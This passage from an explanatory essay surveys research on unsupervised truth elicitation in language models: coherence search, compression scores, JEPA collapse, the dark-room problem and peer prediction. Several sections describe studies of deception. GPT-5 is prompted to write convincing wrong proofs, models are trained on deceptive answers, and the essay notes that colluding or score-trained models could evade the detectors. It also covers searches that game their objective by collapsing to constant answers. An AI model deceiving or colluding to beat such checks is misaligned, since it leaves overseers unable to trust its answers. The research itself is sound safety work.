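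The example also shows how coherence differs from ICM's mutual predictability, which conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones. Someone who has mayonnaise on burgers is certain to have it with fries, and vice versa, so the mayonnaise pair has a mutual predictability of 0, the maximum. If only 1% of people chose mayonnaise and the other four combinations shared the rest equally, the pair's coherence would fall to −6.6, far below the others at −2.0. Its mutual predictability would still be 0, because that measure depends on how well the answers predict one another, not on how rare the whole set is. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures are close on long lists, because once a model has been given enough answers, a few more barely change its predictions.

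### What the theory proves

Qiu and colleagues start from a familiar setting in which some questions do have labels. With $N$ labelled questions, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy of every possible set of answers lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its accuracy on the labelled questions. This is because there are few short descriptions, so a set with a short description is unlikely to match many labels by luck. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, a set of answers that takes 10 bits to describe has an accuracy within 11 percentage points of the measured one. For a set that takes 100 bits, the margin is 32 points. With no labels, the formula gives no guarantee at all.

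The length of a description depends on which probabilities define the code. Qiu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.5, is that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when those probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process because it has learned from the largest sample.

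The paper acknowledges that a method that maximises a lower bound on accuracy needn't be the most accurate, because the bound may be far below the real accuracy. It also doesn't compare coherence with other ways of penalising complexity. The theorem needs $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the description length. For a set of answers that takes 100 bits, $\delta$ has to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about one in 10³⁰). At that level of certainty, the bound is above zero only when there are many more than 200 labels.

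In practice, people maximise coherence without any labels in the objective. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this is equivalent to including labels, because the pretrained model has already absorbed labelled examples from its training text. Their argument requires the right number of unlabelled questions and relies on two approximations that they don't prove. They also warn that many questions from a narrow field can outweigh what the model learned about that field, with no limit on how much accuracy can suffer.

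One experiment used probabilities from different models to measure the coherence of eight chatbots' answers, then compared coherence with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. As the models supplying the probabilities grew, coherence tracked the ratings most closely when those models had only been pretrained, and least closely when they had been trained to please users. This fits the theory, but the ratings reflect people's preferences, so they don't measure truth directly.

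### What happens when the search keeps going

Qiu and colleagues tested the search on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 100 GSM8K problems per run. In their best setting, each round put 25 of the model's current answers in the prompt as worked examples, and the model answered the other 75 problems again. In early trials, the answers sometimes settled into a narrow pattern that was highly coherent and mostly wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave each new answer a 50% chance of coming from the original prompt instead of the current one, and found that this happened less often.

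Over 100 runs of 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Qiu and colleagues also report an average peak of 45.9%, based on each run's most accurate round. A user without an answer key couldn't pick out those rounds, because the coherence score doesn't identify them.

The peak also includes luck. If a model's real accuracy stayed at 36% and each round were a fresh attempt at 100 equally difficult problems, its measured accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, and the best of 40 rounds would average about 46%. A peak of that size can therefore appear without any improvement. The actual rounds weren't independent, though, so this doesn't prove that luck produced the whole difference.

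In a second experiment, average accuracy on 200 problems that the search never used rose from 30.5% to 38.1%. If every run had stopped at the single round that was best on average, accuracy would have been 39.3%. Choosing the best round separately for each run gives 46.6%. The search therefore improved accuracy on new problems by about 8 points, but picking each run's best round afterwards raises the apparent gain to about 16 points.

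On the 100 problems used in the search, this second experiment ended at 44.9% and the first at 35.6%. Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as the same, but the difference is too large to be chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Meta, which makes the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so some of the gain may come from recovering ability that the original prompt did not bring out.

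Coherence can also rise through style alone, because a shared tone makes answers easier to predict from one another, whatever their content. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the science questions in the emotional style too, describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this case partly because the effect was so clear, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

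### Is a plausible set of answers a truthful one?

Qiu and colleagues make a much stronger claim about deception. They argue that a liar can make a single answer plausible, but that making the answers to many related questions jointly plausible "is equivalent to actually being truthful".

Their evidence comes from solutions that GPT-5 wrote to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics. Some were honest attempts. For the others, the prompt asked for solutions that were incorrect but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too small to follow the mathematics, then scored them. Judged one at a time, the deceptive solutions looked more probable than the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues next calculated how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately:

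$$\text{PMI}=\log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_n)-\sum_i\log_2 P(a_i)$$

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, called pointwise mutual information (PMI). This is useful because a weak model could tell the groups apart without understanding the solutions. But it doesn't establish the general claim, because the prompt asked for convincing errors, not for errors that fit together across five problems, and GPT-5 had no chance to learn from the score. Qiu and colleagues say that the measure may not detect deception that arises naturally or that someone has trained to evade it. A model trained to raise PMI could learn to write five deceptive solutions that support one another.

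When the parts of a story imply one another, as in an elaborate conspiracy theory, the PMI formula gives the story a higher score the rarer it is. In the original sauce table, the mayonnaise pair has a PMI of 1.74 and the mustard and ketchup pair has 0.51. If only 1% of people chose mayonnaise, its PMI would rise to 6.6.

Searching for full coherence doesn't reward rarity, but it can still select a false set of answers. Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry about conspiracy theories by pointing out that the pretrained model has learned so many facts that most false stories conflict with at least one of them. Their theory also requires the true set of answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. But the true set can meet this condition and still score lower than a false one. Widespread misconceptions are natural candidates for such a false set, since many people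 repeat them consistently in the writing used to train the model. Joint plausibility therefore amounts to truthfulness only if the model already assigns the true set a higher plausibility than every rival.

### Tests on less convenient data

Most of the successful experiments used convenient data, in which no other feature was more prominent than truth, about half the examples were true, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lacked each of these properties. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM, since it takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, PCA and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one number is larger than another. This last method, called easy-to-hard, is meant to learn a direction for truth on easy questions that also works on hard ones.

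The test of salient features paired a question about which of two maths solutions was right with a distraction unrelated to correctness. When the distraction was a professor's stated preference for one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and putting a solution in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The effect seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

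Natural distractions were worse. When the prompt was about whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by whether they were left-wing or right-wing. When it was about whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Clear instructions didn't prevent this. A commenter on the ICM announcement had seen something similar while replicating the method on everyday moral dilemmas. The model's labels came to separate restrained answers from assertive ones. That difference is real, but it doesn't determine which answer is right.

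Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced data using sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran harmful software. They measured the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random harmful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The safe sequences also differed from the harmful ones in other ways. For example, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the harmful ones, so some methods may have detected who wrote the commands rather than whether they were harmful.

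An imbalance between right and wrong training solutions was less harmful in maths. Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA did much worse when all the solutions were right, but as well as usual or better when all were wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising. If every solution is wrong, every text ending in "true" is a false claim and every text ending in "false" is a correct one, so subtracting each group's average should remove the signal for truth.

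The final test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, since they aren't simply true or false. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from within the maths solutions. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if the opinions all fall in the middle of the maths scores. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. Canavan and colleagues explain that some methods had learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapping came to mark all the liberal answers as correct.

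They also tried combining many probes, in the hope that at least one would follow the truth. These ensembles weighted up to 256 probes either by their agreement with the rest or by their accuracy on the easy labelled questions. The table compares the main methods:

| Method | Political statements: what it followed | News comments: what it followed | Commands, at least 99% safe | Maths and opinions: share of spread from maths |
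|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Political leaning | Sexual explicitness, as asked | 0.75 or less | Under 60% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | 0.75 or less | Under 60% |
| Single PCA probe | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | 0.75 or less | Under 60% |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | 0.87 or 0.67, depending on the model | Under 60% |
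| Ensemble of PCA probes | Factual correctness, as asked | Toxicity at least as much | 0.75 or less | Under 60% |

The PCA ensemble thus solved the problem with political statements but not the one with news comments, and bootstrapping did the reverse. Without labels, a user could not tell which method to trust on a new dataset. Canavan and colleagues also helped the label-free probes by using true labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

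Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind could stay hidden in real use. Their example is a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Its developers would have no labelled cases of this to test it on, and they couldn't judge from good results on school maths whether it worked.

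## What happens when compression or predictability is the target?

Qiu and colleagues showed that a search for coherent answers is in effect a search for answers that compress well. Without added logical rules, the search can end up giving every example the same label. Companies train ordinary language models for months to compress text, but those models don't end up repeating one word. The difference is that the search can change the answers it compresses, whereas an ordinary language model compresses text that people wrote.

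A *two-part code* puts numbers on this. The idea comes from Jorma Rissanen's work on minimum description length in 1978, which *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places in a line running from Claude Shannon's information theory to the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia. The code describes a model $M$, then records whatever the model fails to predict about the data $D$:

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

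Suppose the data are the correct answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of them "yes". The rule "always yes" takes only a few bits to state, but specifying which 500 answers are "no" takes about 995 more. The total is about 1,000 bits, no better than sending the answers one by one. Suppose instead that a predictor is right 90% of the time and assigns each prediction a probability of 90%. Each right prediction takes 0.15 bits and each wrong one takes 3.32 bits, so the 1,000 answers take about 470 bits. The predictor shortens the total if its own description takes less than about 530 bits.

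If the system writes the answers itself, the calculation changes:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, if fixed | Bits for the answers, if the system writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always yes" | A few | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Predictor that is right 90% of the time | Its own length | About 470 | 0 |
| List of all the answers | About 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each model now predicts its own answers perfectly, so only the predictor's length, shown in the first column, affects the score. "Always yes" wins by a wide margin because any information about the questions makes a predictor longer without making it more accurate.

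### Text that the model can't change

During pretraining, a model that always gives "the" a high probability incurs a large loss whenever another word appears, and an infinite loss if that probability is 1. A model that ignores context minimizes its loss by giving each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, and any model that uses context well achieves a lower loss. Pretraining therefore penalizes a constant answer, which would get a perfect score under a majority-vote reward.

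Strictly speaking, the bits for the model count too. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, which is more than most texts anyone would test it on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, point out that the model's size becomes negligible when it compresses enough text. Another solution, *prequential coding*, avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model, and both train it on each passage after the sender transmits it. The total number of bits sent is then the sum of the model's losses on each passage before it trains on that passage, so memorising a passage helps only if it comes up again.

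In practice, researchers usually count only the bits for a test text and ignore the parameters. The list of answers in the table then adds nothing to the count, and a model that has memorised the test text gets a nearly perfect score. Researchers usually guard against this by testing on text newer than the model. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) does this with newly published fiction, news, code and scientific papers, but warns that a model may have seen earlier copies and that the texts have to be replaced as newer models train on them. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also excludes code written or edited by AI models, because it could favour particular families of models. If a model's own writing gets into the test, the model has some control over the data used to score it.

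### What else compresses well

The answer to a hard question is usually a small part of a text. In a 200-token solution to a maths problem, the answer might be a single token. Raising its probability from 10% to 90% saves 3.2 bits, while predicting the phrasing slightly better, by 0.02 bits per token, saves 4 bits in total. Training on compression can therefore reward style more than mathematics, at least until there is little left to gain from style.

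*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging over many tokens can hide an error almost completely. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Its logarithm is the average code length per token, so it is a compression score. In the paper's setting, a model has to copy strings of 0s and 1s, and it always outputs the digit it gives the highest probability. For a broad class of language models, if the model confidently copies one string of each length, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string of that length that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

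For example, a model might be good at copying 1,000 zeros but fail on 999 zeros followed by a 1. If it gives each correct 0 a probability of 99.9% and the final 1 a probability of 0.1%, the whole string takes 11.4 bits to encode, or 0.011 bits per digit, so the score is close to perfect even though the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues also prove that if the loss on the correctly copied string approaches zero as the strings get longer, the gradient from the failed string vanishes too, so training hardly corrects the mistake. They saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B, although the results were noisier.

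Compression scores also depend on confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has an average loss of 0.72 bits per yes-or-no question. One that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 1.01 bits, so it scores worse despite being more accurate. Veličković and colleagues show that a more confident model needs a large enough gain in accuracy to score better. Scoring this way is reasonable if confidence matters, but the model with the better perplexity doesn't always have more right answers.

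The most serious problem for a measure of understanding is that the text may contain a consistent fiction. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability a model assigned to the correct solution with the probabilities it assigned to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would assign the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

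When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the wrong solutions followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Similarly, Krestnikov found that the models didn't prefer real Wikipedia paragraphs to versions in which, for instance, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

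The preference for the truth doesn't seem to depend on the length of the errors' description. Random errors need a longer description than a false rule, because each has to be memorised, but the preference didn't grow when Krestnikov tried false rules that required the model to store more and more constants. It depended instead on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. When a single digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45% in models of up to 3 billion parameters, perhaps only because they were less confident in the right answer. Models did prefer the truth to one false rule of a different kind, so it isn't clear which false rules remove the preference. Krestnikov therefore treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than an established cause.

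Using outside text therefore stops a model from inventing fictions to raise its score, but the model can still learn fictions that its sources share. As Krestnikov puts it, "models compress text, not reality". *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers the related objection that a program can make a .zip file without understanding the contents. It replies that even such a program is sensitive to some structure, and that compressors differ in how much their compression lets them predict. On this view, we can't tell what a system has understood just from knowing that it compresses well.

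### Does better compression go with more ability?

Despite these problems, compression has been a good guide to the ability of pretrained models. Huang and colleagues tested 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and maths, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and maths papers. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that scores fell in a perfectly straight line as bits increased.

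Compression tracks an ability well only if the compressed text matches that ability. When Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with the compression of general web pages, the correlation was much weaker. They also found that the Qwen models they tested, which belong to an early generation of the family used in many majority-vote experiments, did better on maths benchmarks than their compression predicted. A test for memorised text suggested that these models had seen training problems from GSM8K and even test problems from MATH, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the maths correlation. Compression was probably more trustworthy than the benchmark scores here, because having seen benchmark problems raises a model's score without making new papers easier to predict.

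Xuyang and colleagues found no clear relationship when they repeated the coding comparison with newer models, and they suspected the benchmarks were at fault. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark, but only 1 after brief training in the expected format. Xuyang and colleagues then gave every model such training, tested the models on more languages and tasks, and found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the benchmark score. In a relationship of this form, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor, so a small reduction can go with a large gain in ability when a model already compresses well.

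Tan and colleagues ran the largest recent test, on 80 models with text from July 2026. The models' ranking by how well they compressed scientific papers and code closely matched their ranking on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects (rank correlation −0.884). However, a curve based only on the number of parameters accounted for 91.5% of the variation in compression. Larger models tend to do better at both, so size must explain much of the correlation.

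Their results also show that how models rank can depend on the choice of text. Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023, compressed news to 8.23% of its original size, better than the 8.60% of Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from 2026. On Python code, Qwen3.5-9B did better, reaching 4.51% compared with 5.96% for Llama-2-7B.

All these studies used pretrained models, which developers had already trained to lower this kind of score but not yet to follow instructions. That makes compression an exception to the popular form of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says that many teams have worked for years to reduce perplexity on text held out of training, and that reducing it still brings more general ability. On OpenAI's code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are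 natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out a large gap in this record. Perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable through reasoning and other training after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning before answering raises ability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz also asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about the models improved over time. Comparing companies is harder still, since they use different tokens and test texts. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and the two companies split text into tokens in the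 same way.

So a compression score can miss a great deal of progress. But none of this evidence resembles the collapse in majority-vote training.

### Networks that predict their own representations

Predicting every detail of the data can be wasteful. A network that fills in the missing part of a photograph may use much of its capacity on the exact positions of leaves. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of the missing part. Its *encoder* turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and its *predictor* uses the representation of a visible piece to predict that of a hidden one. Yann LeCun proposed JEPA as a general framework in 2022, and *Var-JEPA* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Schmidhuber and Prelinger in 1993.

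With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the predictor, $x$ for the visible piece and $y$ for the hidden one, a simple version of the loss is

$$L=\big\|g(f(x))-f(y)\big\|^2.$$

Suppose the encoder turns every input into (0.3, 0.7), and the predictor always guesses (0.3, 0.7). The loss is then zero for any photographs, because the network only has to predict $f(y)$, which it produces itself, rather than the photographs. Researchers call this outcome *representation collapse*.

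Collapse can also be partial. In *dimensional collapse*, representations still differ from one another, but they vary in far fewer directions than they could. For example, an encoder that produces three numbers per photograph could use them to record the animal, the background and the brightness. After dimensional collapse, all three numbers might rise and fall with the brightness. Checking only that different photographs get different representations would not detect this.

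*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that text is more prone to such losses than images. As long as the representations of hidden image regions vary with their content, a constant summary of the visible part can't predict them, and its error can't fall below a minimum set by that variation. With text, the same freedom that lets a network ignore the leaves lets the encoder make prediction easier by giving several plausible completions the same representation. After "The central bank has", both "raised rates" and "lowered rates" may be plausible. Giving both the same representation makes the hidden words easier to predict but loses the most important part of the sentence.

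### How to keep representations from collapsing

*Contrastive* methods add a comparison with other inputs. They take two views of one photograph, such as two differently cropped copies, and ask the network to pick out the second view from a group of, say, 256. With $s$ for the similarity of two representations, the loss in bits is

$$-\log_2\frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{256}e^{s(x,y_k)}}.$$

A constant encoder makes all 256 similarities equal, so its loss is $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits. An encoder that can tell the photographs apart has a much lower loss. This works because the program records which views came from the same photograph, and the network can't change that record. But the network may match views by some superficial property, such as a shared tint, rather than by what they show.

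*VICReg* rules out a constant encoder without such comparisons, by penalising the network if any number in the representation varies too little across a batch of inputs. A second penalty applies when two numbers vary together, which discourages solutions like the brightness example above. *JEPA-DNA* (2026) applies the same two penalties to a model of DNA sequences. The penalties make the representations vary, but they don't determine what information that variation carries.

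Another method, *SimSiam*, uses a predictor and a *stop-gradient* instead of comparisons or variance penalties. The stop-gradient makes each training step treat the target $f(y)$ as fixed and change the network only through the prediction. A prediction and target that are the same constant still give the lowest possible loss, so the method must work by keeping training away from that solution.

A network with only two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let the encoder multiply its input by $w$ and the predictor multiply the result by $p$. Collapse means that $w$ shrinks to zero. Each input has a shared part with variance 1 and separate noise with variance 0.25. For half the average squared error, very small gradient steps change $w$ at these rates:

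$$\text{without stop-gradient: } \dot w=-w\big[1.25(1+p^2)-2p\big]$$
$$\text{with stop-gradient: } \dot w=wp\,(1-1.25p)$$

The bracket in the upper line is never less than 0.45, so $w$ always shrinks towards zero without a stop-gradient. With a stop-gradient, $w$ grows as long as $p$ is between 0 and 0.8. The predictor changes at the rate $\dot p=w^2(1-1.25p)$, which keeps $w^2-p^2$ constant. If $w$ and $p$ both start at 0.5, both rise to 0.8 and the encoder does not collapse. But if $p$ starts at 1.2 and $w$ at 0.5, $w$ still shrinks to zero, so in this example the stop-gradient prevents collapse only from some starting points.

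Research on larger networks has found similar results. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) describes 2021 work which found that, in SimSiam-like networks with linear predictors, the predictor and the stop-gradient together prevent the gradients from causing collapse. Later analyses found that the predictor indirectly maintains variance. *Drive vs. Decay* itself studies how the predictor's starting values affect collapse.

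Many JEPAs use a related method, in which a second encoder produces the targets, and its parameters are a moving average of the first encoder's. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) notes that this prevents trivial solutions but doesn't explicitly control how the representations are spread. The paper's method adds a penalty to limit how much information about the target leaks through the predictor, but it also keeps the moving average because the penalty doesn't constrain the encoder. LeJEPA, a 2025 method, replaces the moving average with a penalty on the overall shape of the representations.

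*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) traces the dependence on such devices to an incomplete loss. By the rules of probability,

$$-\log p(z_x,z_y)=-\log p(z_y\mid z_x)-\log p(z_x),$$

where $z_x$ and $z_y$ are the two representations. A standard JEPA trains on something like the first term on the right, which measures how well one representation predicts the other. The paper argues that dropping the remaining terms removes a natural defence against collapse, and it proposes training on the full expression.

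A penalty may also guard against collapse in the wrong part of the network. Many systems apply the loss to the output of a small additional network, then discard that network and keep the *backbone* underneath it. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that standard training can leave the backbone's representations dimensionally collapsed even though it guards against collapse in the output, so the paper applies its own penalty to both the backbone and the output.

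### The dark room

An agent that acts in the world can also make its data easy to predict by choosing what to observe. If it is rewarded for predictable input, it can go into a dark room and stay there. Nothing it sees there will surprise it, but it will learn nothing about the world outside. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the *dark-room problem*, a standard objection to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things act to keep surprise low.

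Friston and others reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. An animal in effect expects food, warmth and company, so if it stays in a dark room, it soon becomes hungry, and that hunger counts as surprise. Later versions of the theory also give agents a reason to explore by favoring actions that are likely to reduce uncertainty. These replies work for animals because evolution has fixed many of their expectations. The designer of an artificial agent would have to supply similar expectations and prevent the agent from revising them, because an agent that could learn to expect darkness would have no reason to leave the room.

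Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal is to reward *compression progress*, meaning the number of bits that learning saves on the agent's past observations:

$$r=L_{\text{before}}(h)-L_{\text{after}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations, and the two lengths are those of its description before and after the agent improves its model. An agent in a dark room soon earns nothing, because its observations take only a few bits to describe both before and after. It also earns nothing from a thousand random coin flips, which take 1,000 bits both times. But 1,000 answers that the agent learns to predict with 90% accuracy go from 1,000 bits to about 470, a reward of about 530 if we ignore the extra bits needed to describe the improved model. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) summarises Schmidhuber's view that such progress can explain aspects of curiosity and creativity.

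This reward makes both the dark room and pure noise unattractive, but it doesn't favour important patterns over trivial ones. An agent could keep earning it by studying one wallpaper design after another, as long as each had some regularity the agent hadn't yet learned.

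## Can the criterion be repaired so that empty solutions score badly?

Some methods described so far already include a repair. Internal Coherence Maximization subtracts contradictions from its score, and VICReg penalises representations that vary too little, because otherwise a constant output would score best. Other repairs target more kinds of empty solution, and they differ in which kinds they miss and how much outside information they need.

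### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If a course rewards students for matching each other's grades on a pile of essays, they can all give every essay a B without reading it. *Peer prediction* is the study of payment rules that discourage this when nobody can check the grades themselves. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule for yes-or-no judgments. A rater gains by agreeing with another rater on the same question, but loses whatever agreement their answers to different questions would produce anyway:

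$$\text{score}=P(\text{agree on the same question})-P(\text{agree across different questions})$$

Suppose the true answer is "yes" for half the questions, and half the questions have a cheerful tone that has nothing to do with the answer. The score then depends on what the two raters do:

| Both raters | Agree on the same question | Agree across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
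| Toss coins separately | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Answer honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Reverse their honest answers | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Say "yes" if the tone is cheerful | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Under the rule, a model that gives the same answer to every maths problem, as Shafayat and colleagues' model came to do with "1", would drop from a perfect score to 0. A model that solves the problems would lose little, since different maths problems seldom have the same answer.

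Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to abandon it. They also proved that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher reward. Raters who all reverse their answers score the same as honest raters, but even a small chance of being paired with a trusted honest rater makes honesty score higher. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers.

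The theorem assumes that each rater can observe only one thing about each question, so it doesn't cover the bottom row of the table, where raters who follow the tone earn more than honest ones. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. A student grading an essay can see its length and count its grammatical mistakes at a glance, and other students will see the same. When such signals exist, a rule based only on the raters' reports can't separate the signal it should reward from the others. Gao and colleagues proved that no such rule can guarantee that honesty earns the most unless its designer knows how the signals are distributed.

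So a stable wrong belief, a consistent fiction and a salient non-truth feature can all still score well after the subtraction. Any of them gets 0.5 if it splits the questions evenly and both raters follow it exactly. Ruling out constant answers still leaves solutions like Ding's network, which learned balanced and confident answers based on an irrelevant pattern. The problem is worse when the true answers are unevenly split. If only 1% of them are "yes", honest raters of the same skill score about 0.01, while raters who follow the tone still score 0.5.

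### What a few trusted answers add

Trusted answers can help, but mixing them with peer agreement makes them less useful. Suppose a share $t$ of each rater's comparisons is with a trusted person, who agrees with honest raters 80% of the time. Raters who all follow the tone score 0 against the trusted person and 0.5 against each other, so they average $0.5(1-t)$. Honest raters average 0.3, so they score higher only if $t$ is above 40%.

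If the rule instead ignores peers and pays a fixed amount whenever no trusted answer is available, following the tone earns nothing extra and honesty earns $0.3t$. So honesty earns more for any $t$ above zero, provided the pay covers the effort. Gao and colleagues proved more generally that this simpler scheme needs fewer trusted reports than every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of.

This matters for training because samples from one model share their parameters. A human rater who considers following the tone has to guess whether other raters will do the same. A gradient step changes both sides of every comparison at once, so the model can move to the higher-scoring solution without this coordination problem.

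The criterion can also be repaired when the irrelevant feature is known. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect workers who copy a chatbot's answers. They collect the chatbot's answers themselves, then subtract agreement only across questions that the chatbot answered the same way. Two workers who copy every answer agree on all such pairs of questions, so they score 0. In the table's example, comparing only questions with the same tone would likewise reduce the bottom row to 0 and leave honest raters at 0.3.

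Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the correction on two sets of subjective labels with five common chatbots. After the correction, people's answers were more strongly related to each other than the chatbots' answers were, as long as the reference answers came from the model the cheaters used. This difference is enough to detect simple copying. But separate answers from the chatbots also stayed somewhat related, and detecting a worker who cleverly mixes honest and copied answers might require many true labels. The method also doesn't correct for a feature that nobody thought to measure.

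### Peer prediction with language models

Free text needs a different way to measure agreement, since two good essays rarely match word for word. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, prompt a language model to judge how much information two responses share rather than how good they are. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the score as the rate at which the judge detects a link between paired responses, minus the rate at which it detects a link between independent responses. If every question gets the same empty response, the two rates are equal and the score is 0. Under adversarial attacks, the method kept an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, while other approaches could fall towards 0.5.

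Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction for training. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, $A_t$, before and after it sees another model's answer, $A_s$. The second model earns

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

An answer earns little if the expert could have predicted it anyway. Qiu, Carroll and Allen used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one with instructions to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, and used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

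Peer prediction also seemed to improve as the size gap between the judge and the models widened. It still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the judge, while direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

These results are encouraging for a weak scorer, but the setting was favourable. Three of the four copies had no instruction to deceive, so honest answers were probably the easiest to predict from one another. The training pairs were also fixed in advance, so the model could not try new answers against the score. Qiu, Carroll and Allen note that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not participants who collude. The formula is also the pointwise mutual information from the earlier work on coherence, so it can favour rare stories whose parts imply one another.

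*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) observes that, despite a large literature, few rules give good incentives without assumptions about how the raters' information is related. When the raters are language models, training changes that relation.

### Messages that have to carry information

In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) showed with two small networks that a similar subtraction can prevent collapse during training. A "speaker" network received worked examples of a hidden rule for changing a grid of coloured cells. It sent eight symbols to an "executor" network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid without access to the examples. The speaker's reward depended on the executor's success.

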